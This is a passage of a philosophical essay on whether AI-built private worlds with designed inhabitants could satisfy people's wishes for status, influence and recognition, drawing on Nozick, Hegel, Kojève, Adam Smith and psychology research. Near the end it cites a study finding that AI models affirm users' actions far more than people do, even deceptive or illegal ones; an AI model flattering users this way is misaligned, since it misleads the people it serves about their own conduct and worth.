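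A survey of 315 Americans gave a similar result, and the link held after the researchers allowed for income, education and how outgoing people were. Respected people seemed happier largely because they felt more influential and better accepted. The researchers also followed 116 business students from a month before graduation to nine months after it, when most had moved from a class to a workplace. The students' happiness tended to rise or fall with their standing.

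In the remaining study, an experiment, some participants compared themselves with people nobody respected and others with people everybody respected. The first group reported higher well-being, by a fairly large 0.57 standard deviations. But when Klein et al. repeated this comparison with 6,905 participants, the difference was −0.04, indistinguishable from zero. Briefly imagining oneself above or below others therefore does not seem to change well-being, though the failed replication is not evidence against the studies of real groups.

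Anderson and Hildreth (2024), in *Status and subjective well-being*, used a more direct method. They told students, falsely, how highly the other members of a small group had rated them on a seven-point scale, and how highly the group had rated everyone else. Each rating was either 4 or 6. The first experiment had 226 participants and the second had 405. In the second, half the participants first wrote about the values that mattered most to them. The table shows average well-being, where zero is roughly the average for the experiment.

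| Own rating | Others' rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Second experiment, after writing about values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 6 | −0.41 | −0.42 | −0.39 |

The results pose a problem for Rawls's view. Without the writing exercise, students in groups where everyone received a 6 were hardly happier than those in groups where everyone received a 4, so mutual respect did them little good when everyone got the same amount. Students who had written about their values did benefit when everyone received a 6, but this was one of several comparisons, and the exercise did not reliably change the effects of rank overall.

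The results also only weakly support the idea that everyone needs a first place. Being the only one with a high rating clearly helped in the first experiment but added very little in the second. In both, the worst position by far was having a low rating when everyone else had a high one. Anderson and Hildreth mention earlier research by Tom Tyler and Steven Blader, who found that self-esteem depended mostly on being a member in good standing and very little on standing above others. A choir might therefore satisfy many people even if only one of them sings the solos, as long as nobody feels like the one poor singer.

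### The limits of attention

Ben's skill at chess earns him esteem only if other people notice it. A reader commenting on *Fragmented status doesn’t help* doubts that a teenager whom everyone bullies or ignores could keep believing he was doing well, and suggests that attention connects people's opinion of themselves with their actual status. Anyone can invent a new scale and come first on it, but other people have limited time to pay attention to it.

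Suppose each of *N* people is awake for 16 hours a day, and let *a*ᵢⱼ be the number of hours that person *i* spends attending to person *j*. If someone attends to several people at once, divide the time among them. Nobody can give more than 16 hours, so

Σᵢ Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ ≤ 16*N*

Every hour of attention that one person receives must come from someone else, so the average received cannot exceed 16 waking hours a day, however many scales people invent. In practice it would be much lower, because people also attend to their work, their surroundings and themselves.

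This strictly limits how many people can be famous. A singer who holds a million people's attention for an hour receives a million hours of attention. Eight billion people have 128 billion waking hours a day between them, so at most 128,000 people, or one in 62,500, could have such an audience on any one day. Even that would require everyone to spend every waking moment listening to famous people. Longer waking days or faster minds would increase the total attention available.

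The limit on attention matters much less in small groups. If five friends spend two hours together and attend to one another equally, each gives and receives two hours of attention. Esteem also takes little attention to form or keep. A colleague can form a high opinion of someone in a few minutes and keep it for decades, and a teacher can think well of a hundred former pupils without thinking about them every day. So although only a few people can be famous, nearly everyone could have the esteem of a few others who know them well.

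Private worlds would leave people free to form such groups, but might reduce the time people spent on them. An occupant who spent 15 waking hours a day with designed inhabitants would have one hour left for independent minds. If everyone lived this way, people would receive, on average, at most an hour a day of one another's attention. That is enough for a choir practice and a few games of chess each week, but the maximum number of singers who could each have an audience of a million real people would fall from 128,000 to 8,000.

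## Influence over people who are free to leave

A retired teacher may remember with pleasure how thirty children fell silent when she raised her hand. She may also hope that her lessons changed how they live, and be glad that a few of them still visit her. These are all forms of influence, but the first satisfies a desire to command people, the second a desire to make a difference to their lives, and the third a desire to be someone whose company they choose.

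Commanding people means getting them to do something they would not otherwise have done, by telling them to do it. It requires people with plans of their own, but they need not feel any affection for whoever commands them. Making a difference requires someone whose life would have gone differently without another person's help or teaching. That person need not obey, feel grateful or even know who helped, as when an anonymous donor saves a stranger's life. Being chosen as company requires someone who could have gone elsewhere and decided to stay.

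Unconscious characters could fall silent, appear to do well in life and pay visits, but they have no plans to give up, no lives to improve and no choices of their own. Conscious inhabitants could have all three, but their designer would also decide what they want. Nozick encountered this problem in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, decades before Yampolskiy proposed private worlds.

### Why the monarch loses his subjects

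Nozick asks readers to imagine any world they would like to live in, including its inhabitants. Like the founder, every rational inhabitant can then imagine a world they would like better and move there, or they can stay. The inhabitants of each new world have the same choice. A world is stable if everyone in it chooses to stay. Nozick calls a world that anyone may leave an "association". A world that keeps some people in is an "east-berlin", after the city whose government had walled in its citizens.

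Suppose Ben imagines a kingdom with ten subjects who must do whatever he says. They could all move to an identical kingdom without him, and they will if he exploits them. The same reasoning applies to any group of inhabitants who would all do better without the rest. Game theorists have a similar idea called the core, the set of arrangements that no group can improve on for all its members by leaving.

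Nozick then turns the subjects' decision around. Choosing whether to leave Ben is the same as already living without him and choosing whether to let him in. They will accept him only if

U(group with Ben) ≥ U(group without Ben)

where U is the well-being of everyone except Ben. Nozick assumes for simplicity that a single number can represent it. In other words, what the others gain from Ben's presence must be at least as much as what they give up to him.

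Suppose the subjects' lives without Ben are worth 10 points each, or 100 in total. Ben is good company and teaches everyone chess, which adds 2 points to each life. Obeying him lowers the total by an amount that depends on how much he demands.

| Ben's demands | Without Ben | Gain from his presence | Cost of obeying | With Ben | Do they stay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total obedience | 100 | +20 | −50 | 70 | No |
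| Choosing the evening's games | 100 | +20 | −15 | 105 | Yes |
| The most he can demand | 100 | +20 | −20 | 100 | Only just |

If one group offers Ben 15 points' worth of obedience, another that enjoys his company just as much could offer 16, and a third 17. The bidding stops at 20, because beyond that any group would be better off without him. Nozick compares this to a labour market in which firms compete for a worker until the wage equals what the worker adds. He concludes that in a stable world, everyone receives what their presence is worth to the others, unless they all accept some other principle, such as equal shares.

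People who are free to leave may still take orders. A crew will obey a captain who keeps them safe, and a choir will obey a good conductor. But a leader whose followers can leave has to earn authority by being useful or pleasant, and that authority is limited by how much the followers value the leader's presence.

Ben can, however, get more out of the arrangement than he takes from it. Nozick measures what people take by what others give up, and what they get by its value to themselves. An evening's conversation might be worth a great deal to Ben even if his companions give up nothing to provide it. Nozick therefore thinks that nobody would choose to be a "queen bee" whose inferiors could not do without her, and that people would prefer to live among equals with different talents. His own example of a village basketball player, who was happier before Jerry West arrived, casts doubt on this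 guess about psychology.

### When nobody settles down

The freedom to leave does not guarantee that a stable world exists. Nozick notes that if a community's total well-being grew with the square of its membership, people would keep moving to larger communities. Ten people would share 100 points of well-being, or 10 each, while twenty would share 400, or 20 each.

The desire for company can have a similar effect. Suppose each world has room for two people and nobody wants to live alone. Ann prefers Ben to Cara, Ben prefers Cara to Ann, and Cara prefers Ann to Ben. No pair lasts, because one of the two always prefers the person left out, who would gladly accept rather than live alone.

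This example also shows that Nozick's definition of a stable world can lead to a contradiction. The definition is circular, because he calls a world stable if nobody in it can imagine a better world that they believe would be stable. If Ann and Ben's world is stable, then Cara and Ann's is not, because Ann would leave Cara for Ben. Cara then has no stable alternative to living with Ben, so Ben and Cara's world is stable. But then Ben would leave Ann for Cara, so Ann and Ben's world is not stable. If we instead assume that Ann and Ben's world is unstable, similar reasoning implies that it is stable.

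The philosopher Ralf Bader, in *The framework for utopia*, considers the circularity harmless. He argues that one can replace each mention of stability with the conditions for it, world after world, even if the full statement never ends. He also assumes there is some limit to how good worlds can get. This reply works if the chain of comparisons ends somewhere, but the comparisons among Ann, Ben and Cara form a loop and never end.

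Later work on the model rejects the circular definition because of four theorems, called the indeterminacy, stable dystopia, nobody's utopia and redundancy theorems. A dystopia could pass the circular test if, for example, Ben's subjects could all imagine better worlds but expected every one of them to fall apart, and so stayed with a ruler they disliked. The later work favours a simpler definition, under which a world is stable only if nobody can imagine a better one, whether or not the better one would last. By that definition, Ann, Ben and Cara have no stable world.

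The subjects might also stay because moving is expensive or because they have never heard of anywhere else. Bader therefore counts staying as a sign of satisfaction only if nobody forces people to stay and leaving costs them nothing. An occupant who wanted to know whether the inhabitants had chosen his company would have to give them a good alternative and tell them about it.

### Inhabitants who want to serve

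Nozick saw that the freedom to leave would not restrain a founder who could design the inhabitants' wishes. If the founder imagines people who want above all to live in his kingdom, they will stay even as "abject slaves", because to them no other world could be better. No rival group can tempt them away, so the founder can demand anything of them.

Nozick closes this loophole with two restrictions. Under the first, a founder may not describe a world in a way that logically implies that its inhabitants most want to live there, or that they most want to live with a certain person or kind of person and will do whatever that person says. The restriction also covers second and lower preferences, so Ben cannot get round it by making his kingdom everyone's second choice.

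The second restriction covers indirect causes. Ben might say nothing about his subjects' wishes but give them childhoods that, according to his theory of psychology, produce devoted servants. Nozick therefore forbids any description that the founder *knows* will produce such wishes. He does not forbid unforeseen results, because a founder cannot exploit them.

An AI that builds private worlds would make this second restriction hard to apply. If only the occupant's knowledge counts, Ben can remain ignorant and let the AI design the residents' psychology. If the AI's knowledge counts too, and it can predict every mind it makes, the restriction would forbid it to create anyone it expects to prefer Ben's world to all others, which would rule out happy residents as well as slaves.

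Bader suggests the simpler safeguard of generating the population at random, so that nobody can manipulate it. Suppose one randomly generated person in a thousand would be content to serve Ben. To find ten servants, the AI would have to create about 10,000 people and let the rest leave. The ten would be independent minds, and Ben would have found them much as people find friends now. But the other 9,990 would each have as good a claim to a private world as Ben does, so finding ten willing servants would use a great deal of computing capacity.

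Nozick also allows a founder to imagine people who all accept a general principle, even one that happens to favour the founder. Ben could presumably fill his world with people who believe that the best chess players deserve the largest houses. It would be hard to say how this differs, for Ben's purposes, from making people who want him in particular to have a large house.

### Whether the ban is principled

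The ban on designed wishes could look as if it were meant to protect Nozick's result. He says that such wishes would obstruct the derivation, and that if anyone finds another way to cause trouble, he can add a clause to exclude it. Bader likewise says the ban keeps the model from becoming trivial. If founders could specify preferences, they could declare that everyone considered their world the best, and we could learn nothing about the world from its stability.

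Nozick also gives a reason that does not depend on the derivation. Only the founder has imagined the others, so the founder and the inhabitants are not on an equal footing even if they have equal rights to leave. If the founder has already decided that the inhabitants will never want to leave, the right to do so does little for them.

This reason should apply equally to wishes that someone alters later. But when Nozick applies the model to real communities, he argues that the best framework lets everyone live in the community they like best. Bader points out that this argument depends only on whether people's preferences match their communities at a given time, so it gives no grounds for objecting to a community that achieves the match by brainwashing or killing dissatisfied people. Ben could therefore create his subjects without breaking the ban and later rewrite the wishes of anyone who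 complained.

To exclude this, one has to ask where people's wishes came from. Philosophical Disquisitions' *What is Utopia?* (2016), a blog post about the model, gives the example of a mother who once hoped to be a dancer and drills the same ambition into her child. When the child grows up and wants to dance, it is doubtful that a world of dancing is the best one for that person. The post considers requiring people's judgments to be authentic, but finds no agreement on what makes a judgment authentic. If causes outside our control produce all our wishes, there may be no sharp line between manipulated wishes and natural ones. The requirement would also weaken one of the main attractions of Nozick's argument, its neutrality about what a good life is.

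The line is blurred, but some cases fall clearly on one side or the other. The mother's plan can fail because her child also meets teachers, friends and people who hate dancing, whereas a designer who writes a wish directly into a mind doesn't face that risk.

For someone who wants to be chosen as company, the ban also needs no support from morality or mathematics. If Ben writes Cara's preference for him, then Ben has made the choice, and what he wanted was for Cara to make it. Designed wishes spoil command in a different way. Ben wants people to set aside their own plans when he tells them to, but servants who want only to serve have no other plans to set aside. If all he wants is a clean palace, they will do very well, but so would a machine. (Whether their praise could be worth anything to him is a separate question.)

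Roko relies on informed consent instead of a ban, but Thomas Cederborg points out that informed consent has a loophole too. A clever AI could create someone who believed they had a duty to be created, and who would therefore consent enthusiastically and then suffer terribly. Roko mentions the class that children take in Scott Alexander's archipelago as a possible remedy, but the designer could choose a mind that would learn about every alternative and still feel bound to stay.

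### What demand for real people would look like

Nozick expected people to avoid worlds of inferiors, but Roko calls the wish to be on top of a populated world a "binding constraint on utopia". Roko's example is a man who fills his volcano lair with adoring women made for him. They consent to live there, although another world would suit them better. This world is not stable by Nozick's test, because the women would leave if they could. The test requires people to prefer their world to every alternative they can imagine, not just to accept it.

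Roko gives no evidence that most people have this wish. If they do, real people cannot satisfy it for one another. Suppose each of eight billion people wanted nine full-time subordinates. They would need 72 billion, and none of the eight billion would be available, because each would be ruling. Groups of ten could take turns, but each member would then rule for a tenth of the time and obey for the rest. Bader points out more generally that everyone's wishes about their own community could in principle be satisfied together, while wishes about other people often conflict. The wish to rule people who would rather not obey is one of these conflicting wishes.

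Roger Williams's fiction gives a grim picture of how such people might trade. In his novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, a superintelligent machine gives everyone whatever they ask for. His short story "A Casino Odyssey in Cyberspace" is set in the same world, where money has lost its use and a casino needs something else to gamble with. A reader's comment on the blog post *Suffering is what makes it special* quotes the story's description of the casino's currency, the Bugsy, as "backed by human misery". The Bugsy buys the one thing people cannot simply ask the machine for, the suffering of a real person rather than a copy or simulation.

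People in such a world would not need payment for food, housing or medicine, so they would sell their own suffering only if they wanted something else that the machine will not provide. If the only such thing a Bugsy buys is power over other real people, the sellers must want that power too, or at least the thrill of gambling for it. People who wanted neither would have no reason to sell, so buyers could get power only over people who shared their tastes, and not over contented people.

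The story also doesn't specify what the buyers are paying for. They may need only a mind that really feels pain, in which case a conscious designed inhabitant would meet their demand, and the machine would have to refuse to make one. But if they need someone who had a life of their own and gave up part of it, only an independent mind could meet that demand.

*Suffering is what makes it special* imagines a less extreme version, in which material goods are free and less than 1% of people can still do useful work. The post suggests paying those people in status, and predicts that manual work would be worth more when someone of high rank did it, because the humiliation would add to its value. It compares this to diamonds, which laboratories can now make cheaply, though many people still prefer mined stones, as if the others were cheating. The post acknowledges that advertising is part of the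 reason, so some of that demand may be fashion. If demand for other people's obedience is also partly fashion, it could fade.

### Helping someone who really needs help

Most people who want influence do not want anyone to suffer. A doctor wants to cure people and a teacher wants to teach them. But these desires also depend on other people having problems that a private world would abolish, such as illness.

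In Williams's novel, the machine may not allow any human to come to harm through its inaction, so a lifeguard would never save anybody because the machine would always rescue the swimmer first. Caroline, one of the main characters, can have anything she wants except the sense that her life has meaning.

An occupant could have people created for the occupant to rescue. If these people weren't conscious, rescuing them would be a game that might be exciting but would help nobody. If they were conscious, both the harm and the relief would be real. Suppose a designed patient has a well-being of 10, an illness made for the occupant lowers it to 4, and the occupant's treatment restores it to 10. The treatment gives the patient 6 points, but this only reverses the loss from the illness, and the patient has been ill so that someone else could feel useful. The occupant may have given the patient a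 good life by having them created, but could have done so without the illness.

Ignorance is less objectionable than illness, since every new mind has to start by knowing very little. A teacher in a private world could have conscious pupils who really learned from her. But an AI could probably teach them better, or could have created them already knowing the material. If it held back so that she could have a class, her teaching would make a difference only because the AI had not given the pupils that knowledge itself.

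Some needs would survive without anyone arranging them, because they are for particular people. A woman whose brother has died may want to talk to others who knew him. A man who wronged a friend years ago needs that friend's forgiveness, and a perfect imitation of the friend cannot give it. Old friends may miss each other. An AI could put these people in touch but could not take their place, so anyone who wanted to be useful could start by visiting. Private worlds might make such needs more common by drawing people apart.

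## What recognition requires of the person who gives it

A man whose colleagues have never listened to him may want them to answer his objections and let him finish his sentences, as they do for one another, or he may want them to think his ideas are good. A private world could surround him with attentive listeners, but whether that would satisfy him depends on which of these he wants and on who or what is listening.

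### Respect and esteem

People often say that everyone deserves respect and that respect has to be earned. The philosopher Stephen Darwall's "Two Kinds of Respect" (1977) explains how both can be true. "Recognition respect" means giving proper weight to what someone is when deciding how to act, and every person has a claim to it simply as a person. "Appraisal respect" is a favourable judgment of someone's character or conduct, so it varies with what they have done. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recognition* compares appraisal respect to esteem. The man wants recognition respect if he wants a hearing, and esteem if he wants admiration.

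One person can gain this kind of respect without others losing any. Colleagues can start listening to one more person without listening less to anyone else, though their meetings may take longer. Esteem is comparative, so a referee who calls every applicant outstanding helps none of them. Comparison matters less for some merits, such as honesty, since a judge can think well of every honest witness.

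Respect used to be more like esteem, because older societies honoured people according to their group's place in a hierarchy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of Charles Taylor's work, honour later split into equal respect for everyone and esteem for individual achievements. Mordacci's *A Short History and Theory of Respect* also treats the hierarchical meaning of respect as the basic one, and credits the egalitarian meaning mainly to the Enlightenment, above all to Kant. A nobleman's honour was worth having partly because commoners lacked it. Equal respect keeps its value when everyone has it, so societies have already taken one kind of recognition out of the competition for rank without separating people.

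### Hegel's master and servant

Even equal respect has to come from somebody. The best-known account of what that person must be like is a short, difficult passage in *The Phenomenology of Mind* (1807) by the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel.

Hegel imagines two self-conscious beings who meet for the first time. Each sees the other as little more than an object. Each is certain of itself, but nothing outside it confirms this certainty. Only another self-conscious being can do that, and because that being is independent, it must give its acknowledgment itself: "Action from one side only would be useless." If all went well, the two would "recognize themselves as mutually recognizing one another."

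At first, each tries to prove that it is more than a living thing intent on staying alive, and it can prove this only by risking its life in a fight to the death. But a death would defeat the purpose, because a corpse cannot acknowledge anyone. The fight can lead to recognition only if one of them decides that life matters too, and gives in.

The winner becomes the master, and the loser becomes a servant who works on things so that the master can enjoy them. *Hegel on the Master-Slave Relation* (Siep, 2014) points out that Hegel's word for the servant's condition need not mean slavery, though this servant has no rights and no contract. The servant now acknowledges the master without being acknowledged in return, so the recognition is "one-sided and unequal". The master wanted an independent being to confirm his own independence, but by winning he has made the only candidate dependent on him.

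The servant does better in the long run. He has feared for his life, and he learns discipline by serving. His work also gives things a lasting form in which he can see his own mind, while the master only uses them up.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes an earlier version of the story, in which the conflict begins with property. Someone attacks a neighbour's possessions mainly to remind the neighbour, who took the land without considering anyone else, that the attacker counts too. Getting the goods matters less, so giving the attacker equally good land elsewhere would not settle the complaint.

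### Kojève's version

The Russian-born philosopher Alexandre Kojève lectured on Hegel's book in Paris from 1933 to 1939, and most popular versions of the story owe something to him. His *Introduction to the Reading of Hegel* argues that animals desire things such as food, while human beings also desire other people's desires. They want others to love them or accept their worth, and they will fight over a medal or an enemy's flag, which has no biological use, because other people want it. Kojève concludes that the first human beings must have fought to the death for "pure prestige".

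Kojève explains more bluntly why the master's victory fails. The master regards the slave as an animal or a thing, so the slave's homage has no value for him. To be satisfied, he needs "recognition from one whom he recognizes as worthy of recognizing him", and he has nobody like that. Kojève calls this an "existential impasse". He thinks that only someone who has been a slave and has overcome slavery can be fully satisfied, and he treats all history as the history of the working slave.

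Scholars disagree about how faithful Kojève's reading is to Hegel. Love's (2018) study of Kojève, *The Black Circle*, reports that Robert Pippin finds the reading tendentious, while Michael Forster considers it broadly justified on its own terms. Few scholars take it as a literal account of what Hegel wrote. Arthur (1983) describes it as a quasi-Marxist reading that puts master and servant at the centre of Hegel's whole book. Hegel opens the passage with mutual recognition and presents the fight as a failure to reach it, whereas Kojève makes the fight the origin of humanity. In his later work, Hegel looked for mutual recognition in families, contracts and citizenship, none of which requires anyone to risk death.

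According to Siep, some recent scholars deny that the passage is about social practices or history. If they are right, it tells us little about the psychology of actual masters. Kojève also offers no evidence that masters are dissatisfied, and plenty of kings seem to have enjoyed their subjects' homage. The story is more useful as a source of conditions to test on other cases.

### Three conditions

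Hegel and Kojève together suggest that recognition satisfies the person who receives it only if the person who gives it meets three conditions.

- **The giver is a subject.** Someone must be there to do the acknowledging, which is why a dead opponent is no use to the winner.
- **The giver is free to withhold it.** The servant's acknowledgment comes from fear, and he would have given it to anyone who held the sword.
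- **The recipient recognises the giver in return.** The master fails this condition because he doesn't think the servant's opinion is worth having.

The last two are easy to confuse because the servant fails both. Suppose a tyrant forces a critic he admires to praise his poems. He respects the critic's judgment, but he has not obtained it. Then suppose a snob receives sincere, unforced praise from a gardener he looks down on. It gives him little pleasure, and the fault is his own. He could solve his problem by taking the gardener more seriously, whereas the tyrant can solve his only by letting the critic say what he thinks.

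A giver can be free to withhold recognition even if they could not just as easily have decided otherwise. A mathematician who follows a valid proof cannot help accepting it, and the proof's author is all the more pleased. The mathematician is still free in the sense that matters, because they would have rejected a bad proof and the author had no control over the verdict.

### Smith's bribed judges

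Adam Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), gives a reason why control spoils praise. He distinguishes the desire for praise from the desire for praiseworthiness, which is the desire to deserve praise even if nobody gives it. He writes that someone who applauds us for something we did not do "applauds not us, but another person". A woman who wears make-up, he says, should take little pride in compliments on her complexion, because they remind her of what people would think of her real one.

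Smith's best example is a man who bribes all the judges in a lawsuit. Even a unanimous verdict cannot assure him that he was in the right. A little arithmetic shows why. Suppose he thinks there is a 50% chance that he is in the right, and three judges decide the case separately. If the judges are honest and each reaches the correct verdict 80% of the time, a unanimous decision in his favour raises the probability to

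0.8³ ÷ (0.8³ + 0.2³) = 0.512 ÷ 0.520 ≈ 98%

If he has bribed them, they will decide for him whether he is right or wrong, and the probability stays at 50%.

The judges in this calculation don't need minds; an instrument that was right 80% of the time would work equally well. So if an occupant wants praise only as evidence of merit, a reliable measure of the occupant's work could supply it in a private world without other minds. The occupant could also deserve praise there for proving a hard theorem or bearing pain bravely, but could be generous only if there were someone else to benefit.

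Smith thought that other people's judgments matter to us in proportion to our uncertainty about our own. He knew two distinguished mathematicians, in Glasgow and Edinburgh, who never seemed to mind that the public neglected some of their most valuable work, presumably because they could be certain it was correct. Poets can't be certain of their work in this way, and Racine was so disgusted by the cool reception of *Phèdre* that he decided to stop writing for the stage. An occupant who wrote poetry would therefore need outside opinion more than one who did mathematics.

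But Smith denied that praise is only evidence. The man who bribed the judges also wanted to win his case. According to Smith, nature makes us enjoy other people's approval for its own sake, and very few people can be content with knowing their own merits if nobody else acknowledges them. Undeserved blame shows this more clearly than praise does. Jean Calas was executed in Toulouse for murdering his son, though he was innocent. When a monk urged him to confess, Calas asked whether the monk could really believe him guilty. Calas already knew he was innocent. He wanted another person to believe it, and an actor who pretended to believe it would not have given him that.

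### God and parents

Smith thought only religion could console someone in Calas's position, because God is a judge "whose eye can never be deceived". Belief in such a judge is a good test of the three conditions. Believers value God's recognition more than anyone else's, yet they do not consider themselves God's equals, and God gains nothing from their good opinion. The third condition would therefore be too strict if it required a relationship between equals, as Hegel's mutual recognition seems to. Believers do meet Kojève's weaker version, because they regard God as supremely fit to judge them.

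God meets the other two conditions better. Nobody can bribe or frighten God into a favourable verdict. Smith complains about preachers who promise heaven to monks and friars for their devotions while condemning the heroes, lawgivers and philosophers of the past. He thinks this ascribes to God the habit of rewarding flattery above service, which people consider the worst fault of kings. Such a God would be no less powerful, but his approval would be weaker evidence of a person's merit. God meets the first condition only if he exists. If he does not, believers may have the comfort of his recognition but not the recognition itself.

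Children are a harder test of the three conditions. A three-year-old badly wants her father to admire her drawing, but she has no idea whether he is a good judge of drawings. His love does not depend on the drawing, and a decent parent does not feel free to withdraw that love. The child still seems to receive very valuable recognition from someone who fails two of the conditions.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses two replies from theories of recognition. One is that babies recognise their carers as beings with minds of their own long before they can judge anyone's competence. If so, the child does recognise her father in return, in an elementary way. The other is that recognition need not be mutual, and any proper regard for something valuable counts as recognition, whether or not its object notices. On this view, even an animal can receive recognition, although it may not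 get much satisfaction from it.

The first reply justifies keeping a weak form of the third condition, but neither reply justifies applying the second condition to love. Freedom to withhold matters for esteem because esteem is a judgment, and we learn nothing from a judgment that could not have gone the other way. Children learn to apply this standard as they grow up. By fifteen, the same girl may discount her father's praise of her drawings because he has praised every one, yet value his love as much as ever. Most parents never chose to love their children, so parental love is a difficult case for anyone who thinks a designed admirer's affection must be worthless because its maker built it in.

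### Love, rights and esteem in a private world

Different kinds of recognition need different things from the people who give them. The German philosopher Axel Honneth distinguishes three kinds: love, rights and social esteem. In *Patterns of Intersubjective Recognition*, Honneth (1995) builds on Hegel and the social psychologist George Herbert Mead to argue that people can develop a practical sense of who they are only through recognition from others. In Blunden's (2003) summary, love gives people confidence in their own needs and senses, rights give them self-respect, and recognition of what is unique about them gives them self-esteem. The *Translator's Introduction to Axel Honneth, The Struggle for Recognition* adds Kojève's requirement that all three kinds come from "someone whom one also recognizes".

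Love requires particular people. A man who loves his sister would not accept someone else with the same sense of humour in her place. Philosophers disagree about why. Some think that love responds to the core of a person's individuality, some that it needs no reason at all, and some that the relationship itself is the reason. If the relationship is the reason, an exact copy of the sister would at first lack what mattered most, because the copy had never met him. A conscious inhabitant of a private world could build a history with the occupant over the years, but an unconscious one could only appear to. A child who grew up in a private world would also need someone to become attached to, because research suggests that infants' minds develop properly only if they have that bond. Unconscious carers who behaved perfectly might be enough for the child's development, but they would not love the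 child.

Recognition of rights is different, because rights matter most when someone would like to ignore them. If all the inhabitants of a world do whatever its occupant wants, the occupant has no use for rights against them. This recognition would have to come from people outside the world, who could have taken the occupant's computing capacity but left it alone because it was not theirs. A society that guaranteed everyone a world on equal terms would be recognising them all as equals, so this form of recognition could be part of the proposal's basic design.

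Giving someone a private world could also fail to express respect. Most theorists of recognition agree that institutions can disrespect people, because institutions express the attitudes of those who design and maintain them. A society might give someone a private world because it respected their freedom, or because it was tired of dealing with them. In the second case the gift would be an insult, even if the world were just as pleasant. A society that gives people democratic rights also treats them as able to think about the common good and not just their own interests. Someone who ruled their private world absolutely, but had no vote on how the outside world allocated computing capacity, would be missing that part of respect.

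Social esteem is the hardest of the three to provide. Honneth ties it to achievement, understood as contributing to the common good. On this view, mass unemployment is harmful partly because it denies many people the chance to earn esteem. In private worlds run by a capable AI, almost everybody would be unemployed in this sense. Critics reply that no culture-neutral standard of achievement exists, and that people may value qualities of their own, such as wit or faith, that don't contribute to anything. If the critics are right, people can expect esteem mainly from those who share their standards, and losing their jobs need not deprive them of it.

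People have to know something about a person to esteem them. Taylor argues that praising a culture one knows nothing about, or praising it against one's own convictions, is not esteem and may be a further insult. The same seems true of praising individuals. Someone who had spent ten years designing a cathedral in a private virtual world could earn a real architect's esteem only if the architect came to look at it and was free to dislike it.

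### Self-esteem as a gauge

All these accounts assume that people want recognition itself. The psychologist Mark Leary's theory seems to imply something simpler. *The Relentless Pursuit of Acceptance and Belonging* (Leary and Gabriel, 2022) says that for decades the leading approaches in social psychology concentrated on motives inside the individual, such as the need for self-esteem, and paid less attention to the desire for other people's acceptance. Leary's "sociometer theory", described in *Making Sense of Self-Esteem* (1999), instead treats self-esteem as a gauge of how much other people value their relationships with us. Early humans who lost their place in a group were less likely to survive, so a mechanism that detected signs of rejection while they could still respond would have been useful.

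The theory explains several facts that would be puzzling if self-esteem were a private judgement of oneself. Events affect self-esteem much more when other people know or might find out about them. People's self-esteem depends most on the qualities they believe are important to those close to them. Even the possibility of rejection can lower it. Programmes that raise self-esteem help people, but Leary attributes this to the social skills and other changes that make participants more accepted, or make them feel more accepted.

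If sociometer theory is right, self-esteem is a gauge of social acceptance, and it responds to signs that can mislead. Unconscious characters who smiled, remembered birthdays and asked the occupant of a private world to stay for dinner might therefore satisfy the need for acceptance, at least if the occupant took them for people. Experiments would have to show whether this also happens when people know they are dealing with a machine. The false reading would not be dangerous. Our ancestors needed a warning because rejection could kill them, but people in a private world would not need friends to survive.

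Leary himself draws a different lesson, which is that psychologists have paid too much attention to the monitor and too little to what it measures. In his view, people who protect their self-esteem are typically trying to become more valuable to others, and a high reading is of little use to them if it is wrong. But this is a claim about what the mechanism evolved to do, and people need not want the same thing. A taste for sweetness presumably evolved because sugar provides energy, but people happily put calorie-free sweeteners in their coffee. Love for one's children presumably evolved because it helped to spread one's genes, and hardly any parent would exchange a daughter for a convincing robot. Sociometer theory does not settle which of these the desire for recognition resembles, but Calas's question to the monk suggests that, for some people, it is more like love for a child.

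Researchers also dispute what the gauge measures. Leary mentions an older theory by Jerome Barkow that self-esteem evolved to track dominance, because dominant individuals had better access to mates and resources. JoVE's teaching material describes a more recent relative, "hierometer theory", which links self-esteem to status and admiration. The difference matters for real people as much as for private worlds. If the gauge measures acceptance, everyone in a village could have a high reading at once without any deception, but if it measures status, the villagers would have to compete for high readings as they do for rank.

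## Arguments over whether designed admirers can give recognition

Nora, a poet, lives in a private world and does not know whether her latest poem is any good. She puts the chance at 50%. She shows it to a critic who praises good poems 90% of the time and poor ones 20% of the time, and he praises it. By Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in the light of new evidence, the chance that the poem is good is now

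(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 82%

Praise from a designed admirer who praises everything leaves the chance at 50%, like the verdict of Smith's bribed judges.

Ordering more admirers would not give better evidence that a poem is good. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more likely a good poem is to win praise than a poor one. For the critic, the ratio is 4.5 to 1, and if a second, equally reliable critic whose mistakes were unrelated also praised the poem, the chance that it is good would rise to about 95%. An admirer is as likely to praise a poor poem as a good one, so the ratio is 1 to 1, and praise from a million admirers would add no evidence.

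No one can guarantee Nora informative praise, either. Before the critic reads the poem, there is a 45% chance that he will not praise it, in which case her confidence should drop to 11%. If a designer made his praise certain, she would learn nothing from it.

Current AI models fall between the critic and the admirer. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the actions involved deception or breaking the law. For comparison, praise from a lenient reader who praised 95% of good poems and 60% of poor ones would raise Nora's confidence that a poem is good from 50% to only 61%.

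Misleading praise can harm the person who receives it. Leuenberger points out in *How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be* that people form their picture of themselves largely from others' reactions and use it to plan their lives. Nora, for example, might spend thirty years writing an epic because her admirers praised her sonnets.

This argument covers only praise that people want as evidence. Someone who, like Calas, needed no evidence might still want other people's good opinion.

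### Why esteem is not for sale

The philosopher Jon Elster's chapter *States that are essentially by-products*, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), describes states that people can reach only while aiming at something else. Spontaneity is one, because trying to be spontaneous makes behaviour calculated. He thinks admiration is similar, since nothing impresses us less than behaviour meant to impress.

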